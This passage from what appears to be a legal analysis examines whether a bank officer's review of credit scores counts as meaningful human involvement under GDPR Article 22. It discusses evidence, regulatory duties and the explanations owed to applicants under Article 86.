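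As with the triage clinicians' approvals, the rate of agreement alone can't show who is really deciding, so a court or regulator would have to look at how the officer works. European data protection authorities said in guidelines on Article 22 that human involvement must be more than a token gesture. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. In a bank, the evidence might look like this:

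| What to examine | Suggests the score decides | Suggests the officer decides |
|---|---|---|
| Information | The officer sees only the score | The officer sees the application and can ask for more |
| Time | A few seconds per applicant | Long enough to read the file |
| Authority | A departure needs a manager's permission or counts against the officer | The officer can depart from the score by giving reasons |
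| Written reasons | "Score too low" | Facts that the score missed or got wrong |
| Complaints | The bank runs the score again | Someone considers new facts and sometimes changes the result |

A regulator could also ask the bank to run the test suggested earlier for triage clinicians, in which comparable officers get the same files with different scores.

If the evidence indicates that the score, rather than the officer, determines the decision, the agency that produced the score falls under Article 22. The agency then needs a contract, a law or explicit consent to justify the automated decision, and applicants are entitled to the explanation described in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. The bank's practice may be legal, but calling the officer the decision maker does not remove these duties.

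Because the officer investigates, Article 22 probably does not apply to the decision, but the investigation may not benefit the applicants. Barot describes an experiment in which Green and colleagues asked people to estimate, with an algorithm's help, how likely defendants were to reoffend. The participants did worse than the algorithm alone, could not judge their own performance or the algorithm's, and amplified its bias against certain groups. A regulator should therefore check who received the 40 loans, and whether equally good applicants from other groups were refused.

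Applicants usually can't tell whether the officer who handled their file investigated it or just followed the score. Article 86 could help them once it clearly applies, because the bank would have to explain the AI's role in the procedure. The bank could describe what the score contributed and what else the officer considered, if the officer investigated. Otherwise, to be honest, it might have to say that the applicant's score was poor and that the officer almost never departs from the score.
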